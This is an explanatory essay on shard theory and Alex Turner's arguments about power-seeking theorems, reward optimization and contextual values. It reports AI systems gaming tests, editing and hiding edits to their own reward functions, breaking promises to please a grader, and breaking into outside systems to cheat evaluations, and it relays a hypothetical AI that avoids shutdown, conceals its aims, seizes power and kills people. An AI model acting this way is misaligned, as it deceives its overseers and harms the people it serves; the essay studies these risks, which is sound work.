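# Shard theory and Alex Turner's doubts that trained AI will be an unbounded maximizer

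## 2019–2022: What the power-seeking theorems prove

Shard theory, developed by the researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope from 2022 onwards, is an account of how training shapes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system values. They think training gives an AI many values, each active in particular contexts, rather than one goal it pursues everywhere. Turner had earlier proved theorems that many readers took to show that advanced AI would seek power almost whatever its goals. He later called those theorems practically irrelevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The dispute is over whether a capable AI would want resources without limit.

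In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some results and not others. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which in modern systems is a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, an algorithm adjusts the policy using a number, called the reward, that scores the agent's behaviour. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to describe what the agent itself prefers. These definitions don't guarantee that an agent's utility function matches the reward it was trained on.

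An unbounded maximizer always prefers more of what it values, so extra energy, money or computing power never stops being useful to it. A satisficer accepts any outcome above some threshold. At first glance, an AI that needs only to make at least a hundred paperclips seems much safer than one that tries to make as many as possible.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. It will act to prevent being switched off, because playing no more chess is a terrible outcome by its own standard. It will also gather space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

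The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought an agent could want unlimited resources even when its goal is small. For example, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent maximizes expected utility (utility weighted by probability), so it keeps checking as long as no other action scores higher. Bostrom allowed that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or whose rivals already hold them.

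### Power as a number

Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, set out to turn part of these prose arguments into mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* first appeared online in 2019 and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021 (Turner, Smith and colleagues).

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that reward when it visits the state. Reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives later reward more weight. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward, and V*(s,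 γ) is the total it collects under R starting from state s. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

In everyday speech a powerful person can get what they want, whatever that happens to be. Turner and colleagues made this an average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = average over R of (1 − γ) × V*(s′, γ)

Here s′ is the agent's next state, and the factor (1 − γ) turns a total into an amount per step. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of k final states, and each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best of the k, whose reward averages k/(k + 1), so its power is 1/2 with one final state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

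It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power in this sense, so the claim needed a proof. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a small environment where going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. Yet north-east is the optimal move for two thirds of random reward functions, and for those, going north to gain power would be a detour.

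### What "most" means

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose an agent must choose between a smaller and a larger set of final states. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if some swap of labels carries every state in the smaller set to a state in the larger. In that case, for any reward function under which the smaller set is better, swapping the rewards in the same way gives a reward function under which the larger set is better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

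Turner and colleagues define "most" by grouping reward functions into orbits. A reward function's orbit contains every reward function that can be made by rearranging its values among the states. "Most" reward functions favour the larger set if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the smaller set. Ties therefore count, but if the larger set offers something beyond its copy of the smaller set, more members favour the larger set in at least some orbits.

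For example, suppose an agent can end in one of four outcomes: "off", A, B or C. It must stay on to reach A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes. "Off" gets the 4 in 6 of them, because there are 6 ways to assign the remaining utilities to A, B and C. In the other 18, the best outcome is A, B or C, so an agent that picks the best outcome stays on.

The swaps explain the ratio. If "off" is worth 4, A 3, B 2 and C 1, swapping the value of "off" with that of A, B or C makes that outcome the best. Each of the 6 orders in which "off" is best therefore yields three in which staying on is best, and all 18 are different. Any four distinct utilities give the same count.

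With this method, Turner and colleagues showed that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal at any discount rate, provided the environment has a fairly exact symmetry. The conditions are looser for a perfectly patient agent, whose optimal policies tend to steer towards larger sets of final states. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one given state when it could settle in others, and this implies that it tends to avoid shutdown. A robot can idle in the middle of a room and then move on, but it cannot leave shutdown, so a policy that ends in another state has to avoid shutdown entirely. Similarly, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it optimal to dodge the nearby ghost, although most of them don't resemble the game's score.

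### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Learned policies are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues themselves pointed out. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the argument depends on retargetability rather than optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its utility function, redirects it to different outcomes.

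Consider a procedure that takes a utility function and returns the probability of each outcome. It is n-fold retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a large one if every utility function that makes the small set more likely than the large one has n rearrangements that do the reverse, with no rearrangement counted twice. It follows that in each orbit, at least n times as many utility functions favour the large set as favour the small one. In the toy case, the swaps give n = 3. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least as many utility functions favour the larger set as the smaller, and the size of the majority had been a conjecture.

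Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. That includes agents that are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so, and agents that sample a few options and take the best. It even includes an agent that always picks the worst outcome. In the toy case, "off" is the worst outcome in 6 of the 24 orders, so this agent also stays on in the other 18. The result has little to do with ambition, because it holds whenever there are more ways to be on than off.

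Satisficers qualify too, which matters more, because a threshold looks like an obvious way to curb a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among all outcomes at or above its threshold. Set the threshold at 3 in the toy case, so that the outcomes worth 4 and 3 are acceptable. In 12 of the 24 orders "off" is not among them, and the agent certainly stays on. In the other 12, "off" is one of the two acceptable outcomes and the agent is as likely to stay on as not. No order makes "off" the likelier result. (Turner and Tadepalli's own example has three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0. Their satisficer favours survival in 2 orders of 6 and ties in 4, although the caption gives two thirds, a figure that fits the maximizer but not the satisficer.)

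Satisficing alone therefore does not remove the tendency. A lower threshold does not help either, as the table shows for the same four outcomes. A rule that treats "off" differently from the other outcomes can help.

| How the agent chooses | Orders favouring staying on | Ties | Orders favouring "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| The worst outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random among outcomes worth 3 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |
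| At random among outcomes worth 2 or more | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| "Off" if it is worth 2 or more, otherwise at random among outcomes worth 2 or more | 6 | 0 | 18 |

In the first four rows, the chance of ending "off", averaged over all 24 orders, is one in four, its share of the four outcomes, because these rules depend only on the utilities and not on which outcome has them. The agent in the last row also accepts anything worth 2 or more, but it shuts down whenever shutdown meets that threshold, so the majority reverses and 18 of the 24 orders favour "off". The theorem does not apply to this agent because those 18 orders cannot each have a separate partner among the other 6. The result about satisficers therefore covers agents that choose among acceptable outcomes without favouring any, but not an agent with a low threshold and a built-in preference for doing little.

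Turner and Tadepalli also wanted to extend their argument to trained agents. For these, the retargetable process is training, and its parameter is the reward function. Their example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items will train it to leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, while the first room holds only a key. The trained agent may then stay in the first room if the key earns more than the sword, but it will go for the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Better algorithms seem more retargetable because they can explore more of their environment. Turner and Tadepalli inferred from this that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward functions, train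 agents that seek power, though they labelled the key steps of that inference as speculation.

### What remains unproved

An agent can stay on without taking over anything. Outcome A in the toy case could be "make ten paperclips, then sit idle", and the tally would still be 18 to 6. To conclude that agents which keep their options open will also tend to acquire resources, one has to assume that most outcomes require a great deal of energy or matter. If 99 outcomes in 100 require a planet's worth of energy, the count favours acquiring that much energy by 99 to 1. But this is an assumption about the list of outcomes, not part of the theorem. Turner and colleagues offered resource accumulation only as a conjecture, for optimal policies with γ close to 1, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Turner also made the connection informally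 in 2021, when he agreed with a suggestion by the host of the podcast AXRP that power in the real world would mean accruing generally useful resources.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an older model that deals with resources directly. It divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region. Resources can add to the agent's available actions but never reduce them. An agent that is indifferent to a region therefore loses nothing by stripping it, provided this yields at least as many resources as it uses, and it benefits if its best plan elsewhere requires the extra resources. This comes closer to Bostrom's claim than Turner's theorems do, but it assumes a utility maximizer that can easily acquire resources. It also doesn't settle the disputed point, because the agent has a positive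 reason to take more only if its best plan has a use for more.

The theorems also don't establish how likely any goal is. Turner and colleagues counted every member of an orbit equally, and acknowledged in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice. Suppose that designers and training together produce one of the 6 "off"-first orders nine times out of ten. The count is still 18 to 6, but the maximizer stays on only one time in ten. Similarly, the orbit of a goal about a single room includes goals that assign the same numbers to other places, and nobody is trying to build most of those agents. Turner and colleagues replied that designers do aim for good reward functions but may find it hard to specify ones that avoid bad power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about engineering that the counting argument doesn't support. Philosophers have since disputed how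 much the theorems show. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they are too weak to sustain the case for existential risk, while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence.

Even the direction of the tendency depends on whether one permutes the rewards for actions or for final outcomes. Suppose that in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions, every action except "down" is fatal. A procedure that responds to rewards for single actions will tend to choose one of the other four and die, while one that responds to rewards for final outcomes will tend to choose "down", because it leads to nearly all possible outcomes. So to predict that the agent will survive, one must already know that it chooses actions for their distant consequences.

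That is a fact about the agent's goals, which the theorems take as given. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, treats optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and then extends the theory to learned policies. The extension relies on a guess that different reward functions would give the trained agent different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admitted that they were using "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. They wrote that reward modifies the network during training but does not ensure that the network ends up pursuing reward.

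## 2022–2026: The argument that trained agents do not pursue reward itself

In July 2022 Turner developed that footnote's point into an essay, which he credited largely to conversations with Pope. He argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. Many researchers assumed that they do, partly because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward.

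Reward is the most obvious thing an AI might want without limit. Turner denied that real training leads to anything like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by construction, though he accepted that AIXI itself would kill its operators and then feed itself reward forever.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer takes the reward and skips the pizza. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

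Turner made two claims in the essay. The first is that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily, though he did expect generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. The second is that reward is not a utility function, which would measure how good an outcome is. Reward changes the network so that some kinds of thinking become more likely. Turner therefore urged designers to ask what each reward would strengthen, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

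In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay applies only to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly, without building a model of the environment and planning with it. Companies have used one of them, PPO, to train language models.

### One step of training

The basic policy gradient rule is short:

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(action | situation)

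Here π(action | situation) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage is how much better things went than expected, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the theorem behind the rule.

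Suppose a robot can bin the trash, wander, or press the button that delivers its reward. Its parameters are three scores, one for each action, all starting at 0. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three, so each action starts with a probability of 1/3.

The robot happens to bin the trash, with an advantage of +1 and a learning rate of 0.5. For softmax scores, the gradient is 1 − p for the action taken and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of the action in question. The scores therefore change by 0.5 × (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), or +1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The second row of the table gives the new probabilities, and the third gives the probabilities if the robot next presses the button, again with an advantage of +1.

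| | Bin the trash | Wander | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After binning the trash | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After then pressing the button | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The size of the button's reward doesn't affect the first update, or any later one, until the robot presses the button. In this example, the probability of pressing even falls before then. But a single press makes pressing the most likely action. If that press had an advantage of +3, the probability of pressing would jump to 0.66. So the update rule doesn't protect against reward-seeking once an agent has pressed the button. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee how pressing the button would affect it.

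This robot has only three scores and no reasons for acting. In a neural network, the same rule strengthens whatever computation made the action more likely. If a robot run by such a network binned the trash because it recognized trash next to a bin, training strengthens that habit, but if it did so because it expected a reward, training strengthens reward-seeking. The result depends on what the network was already computing. Turner's case in 2022 rested on a guess that, early in training, the network would have thoughts about the task but not about reward.

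### Selecting for reward

Turner used evolution to answer the objection that training selects for policies that get high reward, and so should produce policies that pursue it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. This refutes the general principle that selecting for something produces an agent that pursues it, but we can't infer from it how often training will produce a reward optimizer, since evolution differs from gradient descent in many ways.

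He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this requires reward and task to coincide perfectly during training, which he called an extremely strong condition. If 5 out of 100 programming tasks have faulty tests that reject a correct program, a policy that always writes correct programs passes 95, while one that writes whatever the tests will accept passes all 100. Christiano expected that an AI with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded, and that gradient descent would favour this over time.

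I think he is right about the pressure, but we can't tell from the 5 faulty tasks what will replace honest work. A policy with a rule of thumb such as "if a test looks wrong, hardcode the answer it checks for" would also pass all 100, without pursuing reward anywhere else.

Turner also argued that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't apply to real agents. Value iteration, one algorithm with this guarantee, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the states that can follow. If taking a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, the estimates eventually rise all along the route and the agent travels there. Real agents can't learn this way, because a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The theorems therefore don't show that reward-seeking is inevitable,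 but it could still be likely, since an agent that understands what the button does might press it without ever having pressed it before.

Turner expected such an agent to refuse to press the button. An AI that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and then less trash would get put away. He noted that agents with most other goals would have the same reason to refuse, because of instrumental convergence, the idea behind his own theorems. Pope added that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it doesn't endorse, and called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Turner's argument removes reward as a goal that an AI might pursue without limit, but the same reasoning implies that an AI with almost any other goal still has a motive to seek power.

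### Agents that plan

Much of the later criticism concerned systems that plan. The writer Gwern Branwen used AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, as a counterexample. It combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. Enough search corrects for errors in the network's estimates, and the program plays to win, which is what it is rewarded for. It will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because a bigger margin brings no extra reward.

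Turner replied that a system like this need not care about the reward signal. It could instead care about something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning. He agreed that reward would be the target if most of the system's power came from searching directly for reward. Ordinary chess games can't show whether a program cares about reward or winning, because the reward only records who won. A test would have to offer the program a way to record a win without winning.

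Gwern's other objection is harder to dismiss because it also applies to model-free training. For example, a simple network might be trained with REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. It learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A network with memory could be trained the same way, but with access to its past rewards and with the rewarded lever changing often. Even with its parameters frozen, this network will switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, so a model-free method has trained a policy that tracks reward.

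This shows that one can't infer from the training rule alone that the trained policy ignores reward. It doesn't show that the policy is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so there is no task separate from getting reward.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, broadly agreed with Turner but would have weakened "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". If reward and task go together in the first few examples, he wrote, an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. I find this the most defensible version of the claim, but it means that we would need experiments to find out what an agent wants, and can't assume that any particular AI won't pursue reward.

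### What Turner changed his mind about

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. He replied in a second essay that year that people were using "reward hacking" to mean two different things. One is specification gaming, in which an AI scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. The other is reward optimization, in which it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. He thought almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, which his 2022 essay hadn't been about.

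It isn't always clear whether an AI has tampered with its reward or earned it in an unintended way. One reader gave the example of an AI that was told to make a program run faster and changed the timer to report zero seconds. Byrnes preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera, but accepted that there would be edge cases. Turner's 2022 definition makes the distinction harder to draw, because a model that reliably hardcodes answers, and so gets reward without doing the task, would seem to qualify as a reward optimizer. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that, under one common definition, nobody can identify reward hacking without knowing what reward the model was trained on.

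Turner withdrew one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. He considered this as unlikely as a robot in a blue room thinking about making the wall blue. But a language model is trained on text before reinforcement learning begins, and from that text it learns about reward and about AIs that seek it. Turner admitted that he hadn't understood this, and that training could reinforce thoughts about reward.

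That is one of three reasons he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. The second is that models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always chase reward, and may behave that way once they see themselves as smart AIs. The third is that AI systems are easier to steer than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

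He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. For a published result to prove him wrong, it must meet three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximize reward.
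- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by changing the reward function or stored values, for example, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

His other prediction is about whether reinforcement learning would cause the behaviour. To refute it, a result must meet all three conditions and also rule out imitation of stories about AI. Researchers could rule out imitation by finding the same behaviour in a model that had read nothing about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AI are removed, or by tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

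The third condition makes the prediction much harder to disprove than it would be under the 2022 definition. Even if an AI chose reward over the task every time, Turner's prediction would still be correct as long as the AI never interfered with the signal.

### Do models seek reward?

Turner's main evidence was Sycophancy to Subterfuge, a 2024 Anthropic paper. The researchers trained a Claude model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. Turner put the number of edits at 8 in 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 in 32,768. His figure is closer to the 7 trials in which the model also hid the edit. Even 45 is only about one in 700, so the result supports his view on tampering. But as he acknowledged, a model can pursue reward without tampering, and in 2025 there was no experimental data on models that do this.

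Specification gaming is common and often deliberate. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and still cheated in 70% when asked not to reward hack. Older systems mostly found exploits by accident, while recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose. But Turner warned against reading too much into a model that writes about getting high reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal.

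A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader, the program that scores its work, and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a programming task it couldn't finish without a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

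| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same happened with harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

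The best evidence so far against the spirit of Turner's first claim is that the late version of o3 often did what it believed would score well, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked for effect, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

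It still doesn't meet Turner's conditions. In most of the tests, the grader's preferences about how to do a task conflicted with those of users or leadership, but the model wasn't offered reward in place of the task. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late model left the task unfinished in 91% of trials, but the early model, which showed much less regard for the grader, did so in 76%. In these tests the model satisfied the grader without interfering with it. The results also come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

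Other models show signs of the same tendency. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes these findings as evidence of awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

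In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into other organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on their tests, and METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how they were being scored. That alone doesn't meet Turner's conditions either, because learning how a test is scored is different from changing the score, and nobody gave the agents a clear choice, across a range of tasks, between getting reward and finishing the task.

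None of these results shows why a model pursues a good score. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being retrained for a bad score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a related possibility, an AI whose ultimate aim is to be the one that developers deploy, and which would give up reward to achieve that. Such an AI is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but it still seeks influence for its own sake.

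## 2022–2026: Shard theory and whether contextual values limit an agent's demands

If training doesn't make an agent value reward, it presumably makes the agent value something else. Pope and Turner gave their account of what that is in a September 2022 essay, "The shard theory of human values". The essay is mainly about people, because humans are the only general intelligences whose values anyone can study.

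The essay makes three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out roughly random and learn what they do during life, rather than being specified by genes. Second, the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, which gives it a model of the world. Third, it learns by reinforcement. Genes hard-wire some crude reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and when these fire, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before.

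Pope and Turner's main example is a baby learning to get juice. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice in front of it, drinks, and tastes sugar. Reinforcement strengthens whatever led to the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to grab a pouch it can see. Once its model of the world includes things out of sight, further rewards make it more likely to turn round for a pouch behind it and, later, to make plans to get one. Pope and Turner call this bundle of influences a juice-shard. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built and that some situations activate more than others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and a "friendship"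 shard forms.

Several shards may be active at once, but the child can carry out only one plan. Pope and Turner call the process of choosing one "bidding". An active juice-shard makes the child more likely to choose plans the child expects to lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to choose others. "Bidding" is a metaphor, and they don't think of shards as small agents with their own models of the world. The theory is meant to explain why people's values look inconsistent. Someone may jump into a pond to save a drowning child but not give money to save a child far away, because the sight of the drowning child activates a shard that a charity appeal barely activates.

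In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) presented the theory as a research programme about reinforcement learners in general, both AI models and humans. Turner was more guarded, guessing that it would hold for AI but pointing out that AI systems won't have the same built-in learning tendencies as people, and that only experiments could settle the question.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view of human nature. He cited a heritability of about 40% for political values, meaning that genetic differences account for about 40% of the differences between people's political values. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies of 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%. Miller also argued that Pope and Turner's account implies that the influence of genes should fade after birth, whereas heritability tends to rise with age.

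Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% for values too. Genes can make reward circuitry differ from one person to the next, and that circuitry shapes values throughout life. This answers the objection, because we can't tell from a heritability figure whether genes wire a value in directly or influence what a person learns to value. But Pope also said the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so twin studies can't do much to confirm it either. The dispute affects how much we can learn about AI from studying humans. It matters less to the theory's account of AI training, since an AI has no genome and its designers choose the rewards.

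### What would limit an agent's demand

Whether an AI with shards would want only a limited amount of resources depends on which property of its values is supposed to limit its demands. The limit might come from a value being active only in some contexts, from the agent having many values, or from each extra unit of resources being worth less to it than the one before.

An AI that wants something only in certain contexts can still want an unlimited amount of it. For example, an AI might care about paperclips only during the one hour a day when it runs a factory, and about answering email the rest of the time. If each extra clip is worth as much to it as the last, then during that hour it always has a reason to order another machine. It stops ordering when the hour ends, but the machines keep running. If it can foresee that it will soon lose interest in clips, it also has a reason to make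 the orders hard to cancel, or to prolong the hour.

Having many values doesn't limit an agent's demands either. Values compete, so none of them may get everything, but the agent can always use more if even one of them is insatiable. Suppose an agent has ten values and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being insatiable. The chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Some of the other values might restrain the agent, for example by making it unwilling to take what belongs to people. But that restraint would depend on which values the agent has, and having many doesn't guarantee it.

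Diminishing returns limit demand, though less firmly than one might expect. In the table, an agent pays a fixed cost for each unit of a resource and stops buying when the next unit would be worth less than it costs.

| What N units are worth to the agent | Units wanted at a cost of 0.1 each | At 0.01 each | At 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| ln N (the natural logarithm) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
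| N up to 10 units, and nothing for more | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With logarithmic value, an agent that has N units values the next one at about 1/N, so it stops when 1/N falls to the value it gives up to get another unit. As the AI gets better at acquiring resources, it gives up less for each unit, and the amount it wants grows with no ceiling. Only the agent in the last row is satisfied with 10 units, and even that agent might use more to check its count, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

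Diminishing returns make a bigger difference when trying to get more is risky. Suppose an agent has 1 unit and could try to seize 1,000, but would be left with 0.01 if it failed. If N units are worth N to the agent, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above about one in a thousand. If they are worth ln N, the chance has to be above 40%. An AI with logarithmic values would still want everything, but would be far less willing to gamble for it.

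The account of how shards form doesn't determine which row an AI would belong in. In the juice example, the child's body supplies a limit, because a full child gets less pleasure from more juice. A reward function that gives the same reward for every paperclip has no such limit.

### The diamond story

Turner himself described an AI with shards and enormous demands in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and for the purposes of the story he didn't mind if the AI killed everyone. He warned that he had made up many of the details and that the story wasn't his best guess about how advanced AI would arrive.

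The AI in the story first learns about the world from a large body of data and by imitating people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. This builds a simple shard that steers the AI toward a diamond when one is nearby. The trainers set harder and harder tasks, from mazes to chess, each with a diamond at the end, and the shard comes to guide the AI's plans in most situations.

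In one part of Turner's story, the trainers try to ensure that the AI is never satisfied with a modest number of diamonds. Turner expected ordinary training to do much of this, because the parts of the shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively get rewarded more often. The trainers also offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, but an agent with steeply diminishing returns would take the certain two. The trainers reward the gamble to remove these diminishing returns, which would have limited the AI's demand for diamonds.

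The developers don't train the AI to seek power, but it learns to anyway because power helps with many training tasks. It hides its intentions until it can take over the world, then kills everyone and starts to improve itself. At this stage its shards still interfere with one another. For example, it may go to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, although it could have collected the 100 first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. All the shards would do better under a single consistent policy, so they strike a bargain, which Turner calls a "values handshake", and the AI adopts one utility function that applies everywhere.

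Turner stressed that the AI is not a pure diamond maximizer, which he considered "anti-natural" and extremely hard to build. It also cares about games, power and, weakly, human approval, but it still kills people. Pope had made a similar concession about the reward button. The story shows that Turner didn't regard contextual values as a safeguard against a takeover. It doesn't show that a typical AI would behave like this, since the trainers in the story wanted an insatiable one.

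The story also relies on early values surviving later training. One reader pointed out that an update strengthens every part of a network that contributed to a success, so it isn't clear why the first shard to work should displace the others. The same reader suspected that the order of learning matters less in very large networks.

### What reflection would do to shards

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2016 model of resource acquisition, published a critique of the diamond story about a week after it appeared. He expected that training a robot to think would reward it for many things besides diamonds, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Its interest in diamonds might also split into interests in glitter, in stones cut a certain way, or in being close to diamonds. Once the AI reflected on these interests and worked out what it wanted overall, he thought, it would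 probably most want a universe filled with something other than diamond. He compared this with a person who loves mocking the other side but feels slightly uneasy about it. The love of mocking is stronger, but that doesn't show it will survive reflection.

Turner replied, much as he had about the reward button, that an AI that decides mostly based on what leads to more diamonds wouldn't adopt a utility function it expected to lead to fewer. He agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly, and that reflection is sensitive enough to deserve much more work, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

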